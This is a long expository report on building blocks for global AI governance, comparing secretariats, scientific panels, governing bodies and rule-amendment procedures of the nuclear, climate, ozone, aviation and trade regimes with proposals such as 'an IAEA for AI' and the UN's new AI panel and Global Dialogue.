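# Building blocks for global AI governance: secretariats, scientific panels, standard-setting and verification bodies borrowed from other international regimes

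## The parts of an international regime and why they are proposed for AI

An international regime is the set of rules that states have agreed on for one subject, such as civil aviation or chemical weapons, together with the bodies that administer them. Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and United Nations officials have proposed copying parts of such regimes for artificial intelligence. They often call for "an IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, or "an IPCC for AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors assess climate research for governments. Some copying has already happened. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, and China leads a new World AI Cooperation Organization.

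People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" usually want only one or two parts of the agency, most often the inspectors, so it helps to look at the parts of these regimes separately first.

Political scientists use a more abstract definition. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines a regime by four things on which states' expectations converge: principles (beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct), norms (general rights and obligations), rules (specific things to do or not to do) and procedures for making collective decisions. In the nuclear field, one norm is that no more states should acquire the bomb, and one rule is the duty to declare nuclear material. Governments can change a regime's rules and procedures without replacing it, but if they abandon its norms, they have a different regime or none. They could therefore change an AI treaty's numerical limit on training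 every year without creating a new regime.

Susan Strange, writing in the same 1982 collection, doubted that regimes have much effect, arguing that they collapse as soon as bargaining power or perceived national interest shifts. Krasner reports that most of the contributors took a middle position, that regimes can matter where states acting separately all end up worse off than they would by coordinating, but not where each state cares only about its lead over the others. Robert Jervis, another contributor, pointed out that few regimes exist in security affairs, which are closer to the second case. No institutional design can settle whether AI is more like trade or more like an arms race.

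### The parts and where they exist

Regimes on very different subjects use much the same parts:

- A governing body is the assembly, council or board in which member states take the regime's decisions. Many regimes have two: a full assembly that meets rarely and a smaller council that meets often.
- A secretariat is the permanent staff. It prepares meetings, collects reports and keeps the work going between sessions.
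- A scientific panel is a standing group of experts that assesses existing research for governments. It does not make rules.
- A standard-setting process turns a general aim into standards, which are written technical specifications or procedures. A standard is voluntary unless a law, treaty or contract makes it binding. Conformity assessment (testing, auditing or certification) establishes whether a product, company or country meets it.
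- An inspectorate does verification: it gathers and checks evidence of whether a state or company keeps an agreed rule. The IAEA's version, a mix of accounting, monitoring and inspection, goes by the name of safeguards.
- Dispute settlement resolves quarrels over what the rules require. A compliance mechanism is the procedure that follows a suspected breach, from questions and help to penalties. Most regimes add inducements, such as money, technology or market access, so that states have a reason to join.

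A state that has bound itself to a treaty is a party to it.

The table compares these parts across six regimes. The nuclear regime combines the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with the IAEA. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the chemical weapons regime, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) runs the aviation regime, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) runs the trade regime. The climate regime is based on a 1992 UN convention and the 2015 Paris Agreement, and the ozone regime on the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

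| Part | Nuclear | Chemical weapons | Climate | Ozone | Aviation | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing body | General Conference; Board of Governors | Conference of the States Parties; Executive Council | Conference of the Parties | Meeting of the Parties | Assembly; Council | Ministerial Conference; General Council |
| Secretariat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scientific panel | No; advisory groups only | Advisory board serving the head of the secretariat | IPCC, a separate body | Three assessment panels | No; technical panels help draft standards | No |
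| Standard-setting | Safety standards, mostly voluntary | In part: lists of controlled chemicals | In part: common rules for national reports | In part: phase-out schedules for listed chemicals | Detailed technical standards | Relies mostly on other bodies' standards |
| Inspectorate | Yes | Yes | No; experts review national reports | No; parties report their own data | Auditors check national oversight | No; members review each other's policies |
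| Disputes and compliance | Board can report a breach to the UN Security Council | Members can suspend a party's rights or go to the UN | Committee that helps and does not punish | Committee, backed by funding and trade limits | Council rules on disputes; states can refuse flights | Panels rule; the winner may retaliate |

All six regimes have a governing body and a secretariat, but their other parts differ. Only the nuclear and chemical regimes send inspectors to look for breaches. Aviation has milder audits, which check whether governments supervise their airlines properly. The climate regime has an elaborate scientific panel and a weak compliance mechanism, while the trade regime is roughly the reverse.

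Some of a regime's enforcement power also comes from outside its organisation. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a volume of case studies by experts on these bodies, explains that ICAO audits safety but leaves individual states to restrict access to their markets. Similarly, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that states and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, apply the export controls on nuclear goods, while the IAEA does not.

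In a chapter of the Microsoft volume, the political scientist Julia Morse follows Robert Keohane in arguing that states fund international bodies because these bodies move information between them, give them more to lose by breaking rules, and make cooperation easier. Morse also reports that the number of treaty-based organisations grew from 66 in 1945 to 313 by the end of the Cold War. That growth has since stalled, and states have turned to informal clubs and task forces, whose number has more than doubled to nearly 150. Anyone who proposes a treaty organisation for AI is therefore asking states to do something they now do much less often.

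### How the borrowing began

On 22 May 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a post about future AI far more capable than human experts. They proposed "something like an IAEA" for any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing resources. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely developers could deploy a model. The founders thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. They suggested that companies start voluntarily and that individual countries follow, and they wanted everything below the threshold to be exempt.

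Three weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that he favoured the idea. According to Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023), he added that only member states could create such an agency. On 18 July the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In the *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN entity and named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC as possible models. Those bodies are best known for inspection, standards and scientific assessment respectively, so support for a new entity left open which parts it would have.

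Academics had proposed an AI control agency before the idea gained famous backers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) dates the original proposal to mid-2023, but *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023), lists earlier academic schemes, at least one of them explicitly modelled on the IAEA. In 2018, France and Canada had also planned an intergovernmental panel on AI modelled on the IPCC.

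Critics immediately attacked the nuclear comparison. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* groups their objections into three: states do not agree on the risk, AI is intangible software whereas nuclear material is physical, and the IAEA has failed. The paper answers the first by pointing to considerable agreement among the key states that frontier AI could threaten national security. The second objection seems the most serious for an inspectorate, but it hardly applies to a scientific panel.

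A further problem is that the IAEA depends on a separate treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the NPT contains the legal commitments and the IAEA checks compliance with them. Inspectors need a rule to inspect against, and AI has no counterpart to the NPT.

### Two ways of sorting the proposals

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, started from the jobs that might need doing internationally. They counted eight. Four concern science and access: safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI and distributing it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. They then grouped the jobs into four imaginary institutions, each with precedents and a characteristic weakness:

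- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus, like the IPCC or the ozone panels. It would have far less research to assess (a recent IPCC report drew on 14,000 papers), and governments might politicise it.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The models are ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, an informal body that sets rules against money laundering. Slow standard-setting and reluctant states are the main worries.
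- A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, much as the Gavi alliance does with vaccines. It could spread dangerous technology along with the useful kind.
- An AI Safety Project would be a large joint laboratory in the manner of CERN, the European particle physics centre. It would need access to models that companies guard closely, and it might pull safety researchers away from the places where developers build those models.

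Maas and Villalobos collected 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them by function into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy and regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits or access.

The two schemes match fairly well. The Commission corresponds to the first of the seven models, the Safety Project to joint research, and the Collaborative to the distribution of benefits. The Governance Organization covers both coordination and enforcement, which the review treats as separate models. Ho and colleagues propose no separate institution for the other two functions: providing a political forum where governments can work towards agreement, as the G7 and the climate conferences do, and warning of accidents and coordinating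 the response.

Neither scheme has a category for dispute settlement, which is odd given how heavily the trade regime relies on it. Sorting by function also places a single organisation in several categories. Maas and Villalobos cite the IAEA as an example of coordination, enforcement and (through its nuclear fuel bank) benefit-sharing. This is a good reason to examine the parts separately, and recent writers increasingly combine parts from different organisations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found several proposals that combine parts of the IAEA, IPCC, CERN and ICAO, in one agency or several. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on IAEA inspections and technical assistance, WTO dispute settlement and the World Health Organization's rules for reporting epidemics.

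States also have alternatives to creating new institutions. Maas and Villalobos note that states can regulate at home and let the effects spread abroad, apply existing international law to AI, or adapt existing organisations, and that recent trends often push them towards the last two.

### What there is to govern

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers train it by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on thousands of specialised AI chips in a data centre. The number of operations is the model's training compute. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who obtains the file containing the weights can copy it like any other file.

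Regulators often use training compute as a rough stand-in for capability, because they can set a threshold before anyone has tested the model. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models above 10^26, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Microsoft cautions that compute does not directly indicate dangerous capability and that thresholds will need to change as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later, and many more organisations could afford it.

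Private companies control most of the models and hardware that an international AI regime would govern. In late 2026, the strongest public models come from the American firms Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), which are some months behind. The United Nations (2024) observed in a white paper on AI governance that a few companies and countries design and manufacture the chips, and that most of the firms profiting from AI are in a handful of countries. This concentration would give a regulator some leverage over hardware, but very little over model weights that are already in circulation.

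The best single figure for the speed of AI progress comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. They stood at about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. If the trend held, which is far from certain, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold while a standard was negotiated over three years.

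### Why borrowed parts may not fit

In his Security Council speech Guterres gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern: powerful models are already in public hands, AI tools can cross borders almost without trace, and private companies lead the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. Adding the speed of change and military value gives five questions to put to each part:

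- Can it keep up? The IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took on its central role with the NPT in 1968 and gained stronger inspection powers only in 1997. Maas and Villalobos report the worry that AI will not allow four decades for this.
- Does it work on private companies? Treaties bind states, while the models, the test results and most of the expertise belong to firms.
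- Can it cope with a general-purpose technology? The same model may draft letters and find security flaws. Ho and colleagues expect trouble in deciding which systems to control, since models at the frontier one year are outdated and widely available the next.
- Does it survive easy copying? Nuclear inspectors account for material that a state cannot duplicate at will. Weights have no such property, though chips and data centres do.
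- Will states accept it for something with military value? Ho and colleagues name two fears that could keep governments out of a strict agreement: that rivals will cheat in secret, and that international inspections will expose state secrets to adversaries.

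## Secretariats: what permanent staff do and how much they can do on their own

The secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), based in Bonn, works towards two large meetings a year, a preparatory session in June and the Conference of the Parties, usually in November. The UNFCCC's *Budget performance for the biennium 2024–2025 as at 31 December 2025* (2026) describes in unusual detail what the secretariat's staff did in those two years.

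Before each session, staff draft the provisional agenda, with a note on each item. They meet the chairs of the preparatory bodies every week and the government presiding over the next conference every two weeks. They train the people who will chair the negotiations and advise them on procedure. They also run the elections to the regime's many committees, and processed 249 nominations in the two years. They admit observer organisations, about 2,000 of which attend each main conference. After the session, they write its official report.

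Between sessions, secretariat staff collect the reports on emissions and climate policy that parties to the Paris Agreement file every two years, and organise the experts who review them. They also serve the Agreement's compliance committee and have prepared more than 250 notifications and letters to parties for it. Other staff help the poorest countries write plans for adapting to climate change.

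Most of this work is clerical, but some of it can shape policy. In 2025 the parties adopted a set of indicators for measuring progress on adaptation, after expert meetings and workshops organised by the secretariat. The staff who organise such workshops and prepare the papers have some say over which options reach the negotiators.

### Four secretariats compared

Secretariats vary greatly in size. The table compares the climate secretariat with those of the IAEA and the WTO, and with the small unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning germ weapons.

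| | IAEA | Climate | WTO | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 2,500 | 181 paid from the core budget in 2025, and others paid from gifts | About 630 on the regular budget (2023) | 4 |
| Budget from members' dues | €442.1 million for 2026 | €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027 together | 204.9 million Swiss francs for 2026, before cuts | About $1.4 million a year around 2020, meetings included |
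| Main work besides meetings | Inspections, safety advice, technical aid | Reviews of national reports, help with plans | Support for dispute panels, trade reviews, training | Collecting annual declarations, matching requests for help with offers |
| Who chooses the head | Board, with the General Conference's approval | UN Secretary-General | Member states, by consensus | UN disarmament office |

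*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives the IAEA's budget. The climate secretariat's budget is from Abnett's *Countries agree 10% increase for UN climate budget*, and its headcount is from Outlook Business' *UN Climate Body Budget Gets 10% Hike at Bonn Climate Talks*. The WTO published its own staff number, and AllMind's *Exclusive-WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears* gives its budget. The philosopher Toby Ord cited the biological weapons figure in *The Precipice* (2020), pointing out that an average McDonald's restaurant has a larger budget.

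The IAEA differs from the other secretariats because it employs inspectors. Verification takes €171.4 million, or 39%, of its 2026 operating budget, about four times what the climate secretariat receives in dues each year for all its work. The inspectors report to the Director General, who reports suspected breaches to the Board of Governors. The agency's statute places the Director General under the Board's control, so the secretariat cannot decide how to respond to a breach it finds. However, the Director General has discretion over how a report describes an uncooperative state, and governments read the wording closely.

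At the other extreme, the biological weapons unit can do little beyond administrative work for the treaty. The parties created it in 2006 with three posts and agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. It receives governments' yearly declarations about their laboratories but has neither the authority nor the staff to check them.

### What makes a secretariat influential

*Managers of Global Change* (2009), by Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner, compares the influence of nine international environmental bureaucracies. The research team looked for three effects: changes in what people know and believe about a problem, in how negotiations run, and in what countries are able to carry out. They then examined whether differences in influence were best explained by the nature of the problem, the bureaucracy's formal mandate and resources, or its people and their ways of working.

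Formal mandate and resources explained less of a secretariat's influence than one might expect. The ozone secretariat in Nairobi had a mandate much like the climate secretariat's and a small fraction of its staff, yet the researchers judged it more influential. This was partly because phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals affected a limited number of industries, many of which found substitutes, and governments could risk letting trusted officials broker compromises. Cutting greenhouse gases affects whole economies, so governments watched the climate staff closely and resisted any initiative from them. Per-Olof Busch, who wrote the chapter on the climate secretariat, described it as living in a straitjacket. The ozone secretariat was also more influential because it had experienced leaders whom both rich and poor countries trusted, while the climate staff had learned to keep strictly to technical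 matters.

The finding about the climate secretariat may be out of date. Thomas Hickmann and colleagues argued in 2021 that it had since gained influence by working with cities, companies and campaign groups, where governments are less protective of their control. The original comparison also rests on case studies and interviews, and with only nine cases it is hard to tell whether a secretariat was influential because its staff were good or because its problem was easy.

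Expertise can give a secretariat influence even when its formal mandate is very limited. WTO members insist that they run the organisation themselves, and its staff cannot bring a case or rule on one. But the staff draft background notes and legal analysis for the panellists who hear trade disputes, most of whom serve part-time. Joost Pauwelyn and Krzysztof Pelc (2022) compared the writing style of panel rulings and concluded that secretariat staff had more control over the drafting than the panellists who signed them.

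AI is much more like climate than ozone here, because the economic and military stakes are high and the most powerful states have the most to lose from secretariat officials who pursue their own ideas. If Biermann and Siebenhüner are right, a broad formal mandate would do little to give an AI secretariat more freedom to act.

### Dues, gifts and the cash shortage

International bodies get most of their money either from assessed dues, which members owe according to an agreed scale, or from voluntary contributions. In the climate regime, the parties approve the core budget, which comes mainly from dues. The Executive Secretary may move this money between departments only within limits the parties have set (UNFCCC, 2026). The Executive Secretary alone approves budgets for projects funded by voluntary contributions.

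Donations tend to shift control from a secretariat's members to its donors, rather than to the secretariat itself. Donors often earmark money for particular projects and pay when it suits them. Only about a third of the climate secretariat's €227.2 million of spending in 2024 and 2025 came from the core budget. It had planned €232.3 million of work from its main fund for donations but spent 41% of that. Online negotiation courses, meant particularly for developing countries, were among the activities that suffered, and one legal team worked with a quarter of its posts empty.

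The parties to the UNFCCC had already decided that the core budget should pay for all essential and recurring work. *Preparation of the budget for the biennium 2026-2027* cites a warning from UN auditors that growing dependence on voluntary contributions was causing operational problems. Even so, the core budget proposed in *Programme budget for the biennium 2026–2027* covered only 84% of the essential and recurring work.

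A secretariat that depends on dues can run short of money when members don't pay. The UN was owed $1.586 billion at the start of December 2025, and the Malaysian news agency Bernama reported that the UN was abolishing 2,900 positions. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, $270 million less than the year before, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 billion budget for 2026 reflects deep cuts*.

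The WTO's budget trouble comes largely from the United States, which owes it 23.09 million Swiss francs, about 11% of a year's budget. The secretariat has planned to cut its 2026 spending by a tenth. The Express Tribune's *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears* lists the proposed savings, which include a hiring freeze, the loss of 39 short-term posts and greater use of low-cost interns. Donations have not filled the gap, and World Trade Scanner's *WTO Report Highlights Strong Technical Assistance Delivery Despite Funding Constraints in 2025* reports that funding for the WTO's main training fund is at its lowest level in 25 years.

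IAEA members froze the agency's budget in cash terms, although the amount of nuclear material under safeguards is at a record high. The freeze left the agency €51 million short of what its secretariat had proposed for 2026 and 2027. The European Union complained in the EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* that more than half the members had not yet paid, and warned of a "looming liquidity crisis".

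The climate secretariat did better at first. In June 2025 nearly 200 countries agreed to raise its core budget by 10%. But the American share is 22% (Colaco, 2025), and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of the climate convention. A withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice. About €18 million of the two-year budget is therefore in doubt unless others cover it.

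A secretariat is exposed to pressure from its largest member if it depends on dues, and from its donors if it depends on gifts. The United States would probably be the largest contributor to an AI secretariat on any normal scale of dues, and American companies would be the most obvious source of gifts. Either kind of dependence is a concern for a body that may have to report unwelcome findings about American AI models.

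### Who staffs the UN's AI bodies

During this shortage, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue, where governments and others discuss AI governance. In the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), member states asked the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources and mandates", that is, without new money. They invited voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations, provided that these were made public.

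Negotiators also avoided giving the job to the obvious candidate, the Secretary-General's own technology office, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. UN agencies with overlapping digital mandates compete for shrinking donor funds, and Oweke describes them lobbying governments for larger roles and slanting procedural advice in their own favor. By his account, governments wanted the UN to handle logistics and leave the substance to the panel, and they preferred to draw staff from across the UN through an existing working group on AI. Oweke represented one side of the negotiations, but the drafts are consistent with his account. The June 2025 text, in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*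 (2025), referred only to capacities from across the UN system, and by July the negotiators had added the working group by name.

ODET ended up coordinating the panel's secretariat anyway. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) names 21 people who staffed it:

- the coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads ODET;
- eight other ODET staff, who handled coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications;
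- nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies, including three from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and two from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU);
- three people from the United Nations University who helped with editing and drafting.

The three drafters answer to the panel on the content of what they write and to their university on administrative matters. This is a sensible way to protect the text from ODET, the office that runs the secretariat, and the United Nations says that no UN official reviews or approves the findings. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, still want a clear firewall, because ODET has its own policies to promote. They also object that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions.

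Their point about money seems the stronger one. The secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without those four donors. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* observes that ODET has few secure posts and relies heavily on gifts. When the panel's co-chairs briefed the General Assembly in June 2026, Yoshua Bengio asked for money for more in-person meetings, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The panel had held only one, in Madrid.

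The Global Dialogue has a joint secretariat of ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Secretary-General's office. The United Nations reports that the secretariat handled 1,532 written submissions and more than 3,000 participants for the first meeting, in July 2026. Two German political foundations, the ASEAN Foundation and the Slovak foreign ministry helped people from developing countries attend. Sharing the work among several agencies keeps any one of them from capturing the Dialogue, but it also means that the Dialogue is nobody's main job. It also spreads financial risks, such as the United States' departure from UNESCO, due at the end of December 2026.

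### Borrowing a secretariat, or doing without

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that grew out of a French and Canadian initiative, uses the secretariat of the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies. The two merged their AI work in 2024. According to GPAI (2026), the OECD's staff track national AI policies, are adding live data on computing capacity and investment, and are building a policy toolkit for governments. They also run the reporting framework through which companies describe how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct. Expert centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo do further work.

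A new body hosted by an existing institution such as the OECD can start quickly because economists, statisticians and a payroll are already in place. But it also inherits the host's membership and reputation. China does not belong to the OECD, and a secretariat that answers mainly to rich democracies would struggle to act as a neutral go-between in an agreement that needed Chinese consent.

The AI summits have no permanent secretariat. Britain held the first in 2023, followed by South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026, and each host staffed its own. A summit run this way needs no treaty or budget vote, and a willing host can act fast. But each new host has also changed the focus. The "AI Safety Summit" became the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi.

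The larger loss is follow-up. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the Paris meeting. Some had not done so by then, and no official body had the task of collecting the documents, comparing them or writing to the companies that were late. Outside researchers kept their own tallies. The climate secretariat's 250 letters are dull work, but promises are easy to forget when no one sends such letters. The summits' most durable product, an annual expert report on AI safety, has a standing secretariat provided by the British government, which suggests that permanent staff help such work last.

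### What an AI secretariat would need

A secretariat that only convened meetings and circulated reports could resemble any of those above, but one that had to judge claims about frontier models would need three things that most secretariats lack.

An AI secretariat would have to compete with AI companies for engineers. Many UN bodies, including the IAEA, pay professional staff on a common scale pegged to the US federal civil service. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs with base salaries above $300,000. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has offered technical staff up to about £145,000, well above normal civil service pay, and has hired from leading labs. Some good people will evidently take a pay cut for interesting public work, though perhaps only up to a certain size.

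Fifty engineers at $300,000 each would cost only $15 million a year, roughly 3% of the IAEA's regular budget. The pay scale is a harder problem, because member states would have to let a junior engineer earn more than the head of the organisation. Governments could instead lend experts and pay them directly, as they already do for some IAEA work. But the UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on experts lent this way. Reports that American intelligence had used the commission for spying helped to destroy its standing, and its successor employed its own staff.

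A secretariat that tests AI models would also need secure computing, because serious testing means running a model many thousands of times. The IAEA's laboratories near Vienna are a precedent for a secretariat owning its technical equipment. Testing models on the developer's servers would be cheaper and would let the developer keep the weights, but the developer could see what the testers are looking for. Governments have funded this work at very different levels. Britain committed an initial £100 million to its AI institute's predecessor in 2023, more than the climate secretariat's core budget for two years, while the American institute received up to $10 million in 2024.

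Finally, the secretariat would need access to models before their release. The UN panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds, so the most worrying models may be ones outsiders cannot buy. The British and American institutes get early access through voluntary agreements with companies. An international secretariat with Chinese and American staff would have a much harder time getting such agreements, and the US government might forbid them.

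The UN panel lacks these resources. Tucker and colleagues point out that it criticises developers for assessing their own models, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The panel seems to have had little choice, because it has three drafters and no test facilities.

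## Governing bodies: who may join, who votes and how rules are updated

A secretariat answers to its governing body. How much that body can do depends on which states belong, how they vote and how easily they can change the rules.

Any state can join the climate convention or the ozone treaty by depositing a document, and almost all have. The WTO is open to any government that can agree terms with the existing members, which took China 15 years. The OECD admits only countries that its members unanimously invite. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975 as a group of seven exporters, and its members still admit newcomers by consensus. Its founders, which included the Soviet Union, shared a technology but not a political outlook.

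### Consensus and reserved seats

The climate and trade regimes decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes if no member present formally objects. The climate regime does so partly because its parties have never agreed on the voting rule in their draft rules of procedure, so each conference applies the other draft rules without it. The WTO's founding treaty allows votes, with one vote per member and majorities of two-thirds or three-quarters for the most important decisions, but members almost never vote.

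Consensus gives every member nearly a veto. A chair can occasionally override an objection, as the Mexican chair of the 2010 climate conference did when Bolivia alone opposed the final package. More often, objectors cause delay. WTO members began negotiating limits on fishing subsidies in 2001, adopted an agreement in 2022 and waited until September 2025 for enough ratifications to bring it into force. Governments accept such delays because consensus prevents others from imposing rules on them.

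The IAEA's Board of Governors reserves seats for states that lead in nuclear technology, but no state has a veto. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in the technology, plus the most advanced member from each of eight world regions not represented among the ten. In practice this fills 13 of the 35 seats, and the General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The Board decides most questions by simple majority. In June 2025 it voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Russia and China were among the three votes against.

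The ICAO Council has 36 seats, which the Assembly fills every three years in three groups: 11 states of chief importance in air transport, 12 that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and 13 chosen for geographical balance. Even leading states have to win election, and Russia lost its seat in 2022, months after it invaded Ukraine.

An AI council on either model would have to decide which states count as leading. The IAEA's history suggests that this is partly a political judgement. In 1977 its Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the more advanced nuclear industry. The United States and China would clearly qualify for an AI council. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15% (reported in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer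 of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). For other states, the answer depends on the measure. The Netherlands, for example, makes indispensable chip-making machines but does not lead in frontier models.

None of these councils gives companies a vote. The International Labour Organization comes closest, because each country's delegation includes one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, who vote independently of their government. In July 2026, the ITU launched a looser arrangement for AI, a purely advisory commission of about 44 members that includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

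### Changing the rules without starting again

States normally change a treaty by negotiating an amendment, which each then ratifies at home. This can take many years. In December 2012 the parties to the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, adopted emissions targets for the years 2013 to 2020. The amendment came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. IAEA members voted in 1999 to enlarge the Board, but by 2025 too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

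The ozone treaty has a faster route for changing the phase-out schedules of chemicals already on its lists. A party proposes an "adjustment" at least six months before a meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties. Six months after official notice, the adjustment binds every party without ratification, including any that voted against it. The parties have used this route repeatedly, always by consensus. In September 2007 they brought forward the phase-out of one family of refrigerants by about ten years, and the change took effect the following May.

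Adjustments cannot add a new chemical. That takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, but none took effect because too few governments formally accepted them. So the 1974 treaty counts silence as acceptance for amendments to its technical rules. Once two-thirds of the parties present and voting in a committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopt an amendment, it fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of world tonnage. A state that objects in time is not bound. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this "tacit acceptance" procedure to bring in security rules for ships and ports. They adopted the rules in December 2002, and the rules applied from July 2004.

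| Route | Support needed | Whom it binds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol amendment, 2012 | Consensus in practice, then ratification by three-quarters of parties | States that ratify | 8 years from adoption |
| IAEA Board enlargement, 1999 | Two-thirds of the General Conference, then ratification by two-thirds of members | All members | Not in force by 2025 |
| Ozone amendment on HFC refrigerants, 2016 | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails, then 20 ratifications | States that ratify | 26 months from adoption |
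| Ozone adjustment | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails, with majorities of both developing and other countries | All parties | At least 12 months, including notice |
| Maritime tacit acceptance | Two-thirds vote, and too few objections afterwards | All parties except objectors | At least 24 months, including notice |

Even the fast routes are slow compared with AI progress. At the pace METR measured, AI time horizons would grow about tenfold during the quickest possible ozone adjustment and a hundredfold during the quickest maritime amendment. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN panel estimates a doubling every four to seven months, which means growth by a factor of 3 to 8 in one year and 11 to 64 in two.

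This matters less if the rule is a number that governments can set with a margin. Suppose a treaty required inspections above some amount of training compute. At the rate of falling computing costs that Ho and colleagues cite, a threshold that took a year to change would be out of date by a factor of about three by the time it changed. Negotiators could allow for that, or write in a threshold that falls every year unless the parties vote to stop it. The EU has a quicker procedure than either treaty. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself, and the change stands unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time.

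However, numerical limits are easier to update than other rules. Even a quickly adjusted compute limit could miss a danger that nobody had listed, such as a new way of making a small model much more capable after training. Covering that danger would probably require an amendment, as adding a new chemical does.

Fast procedures also depend on states agreeing in advance to accept votes they may lose. In 2006 a US appeals court held that later decisions by parties to the ozone treaty on pesticide exemptions were political commitments, not law that American courts could enforce. Tacit acceptance also begins only after members vote to adopt a measure. In October 2025 IMO members were due to adopt charges on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened supporters with sanctions and port fees, and governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

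### The UN Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the closest equivalent to a universal assembly for AI, but it cannot adopt rules. The UN General Assembly created it without a vote in August 2025. It meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, and its mandate excludes military AI. Companies, researchers and campaign groups take part alongside governments. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

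The Global Dialogue's first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Union asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

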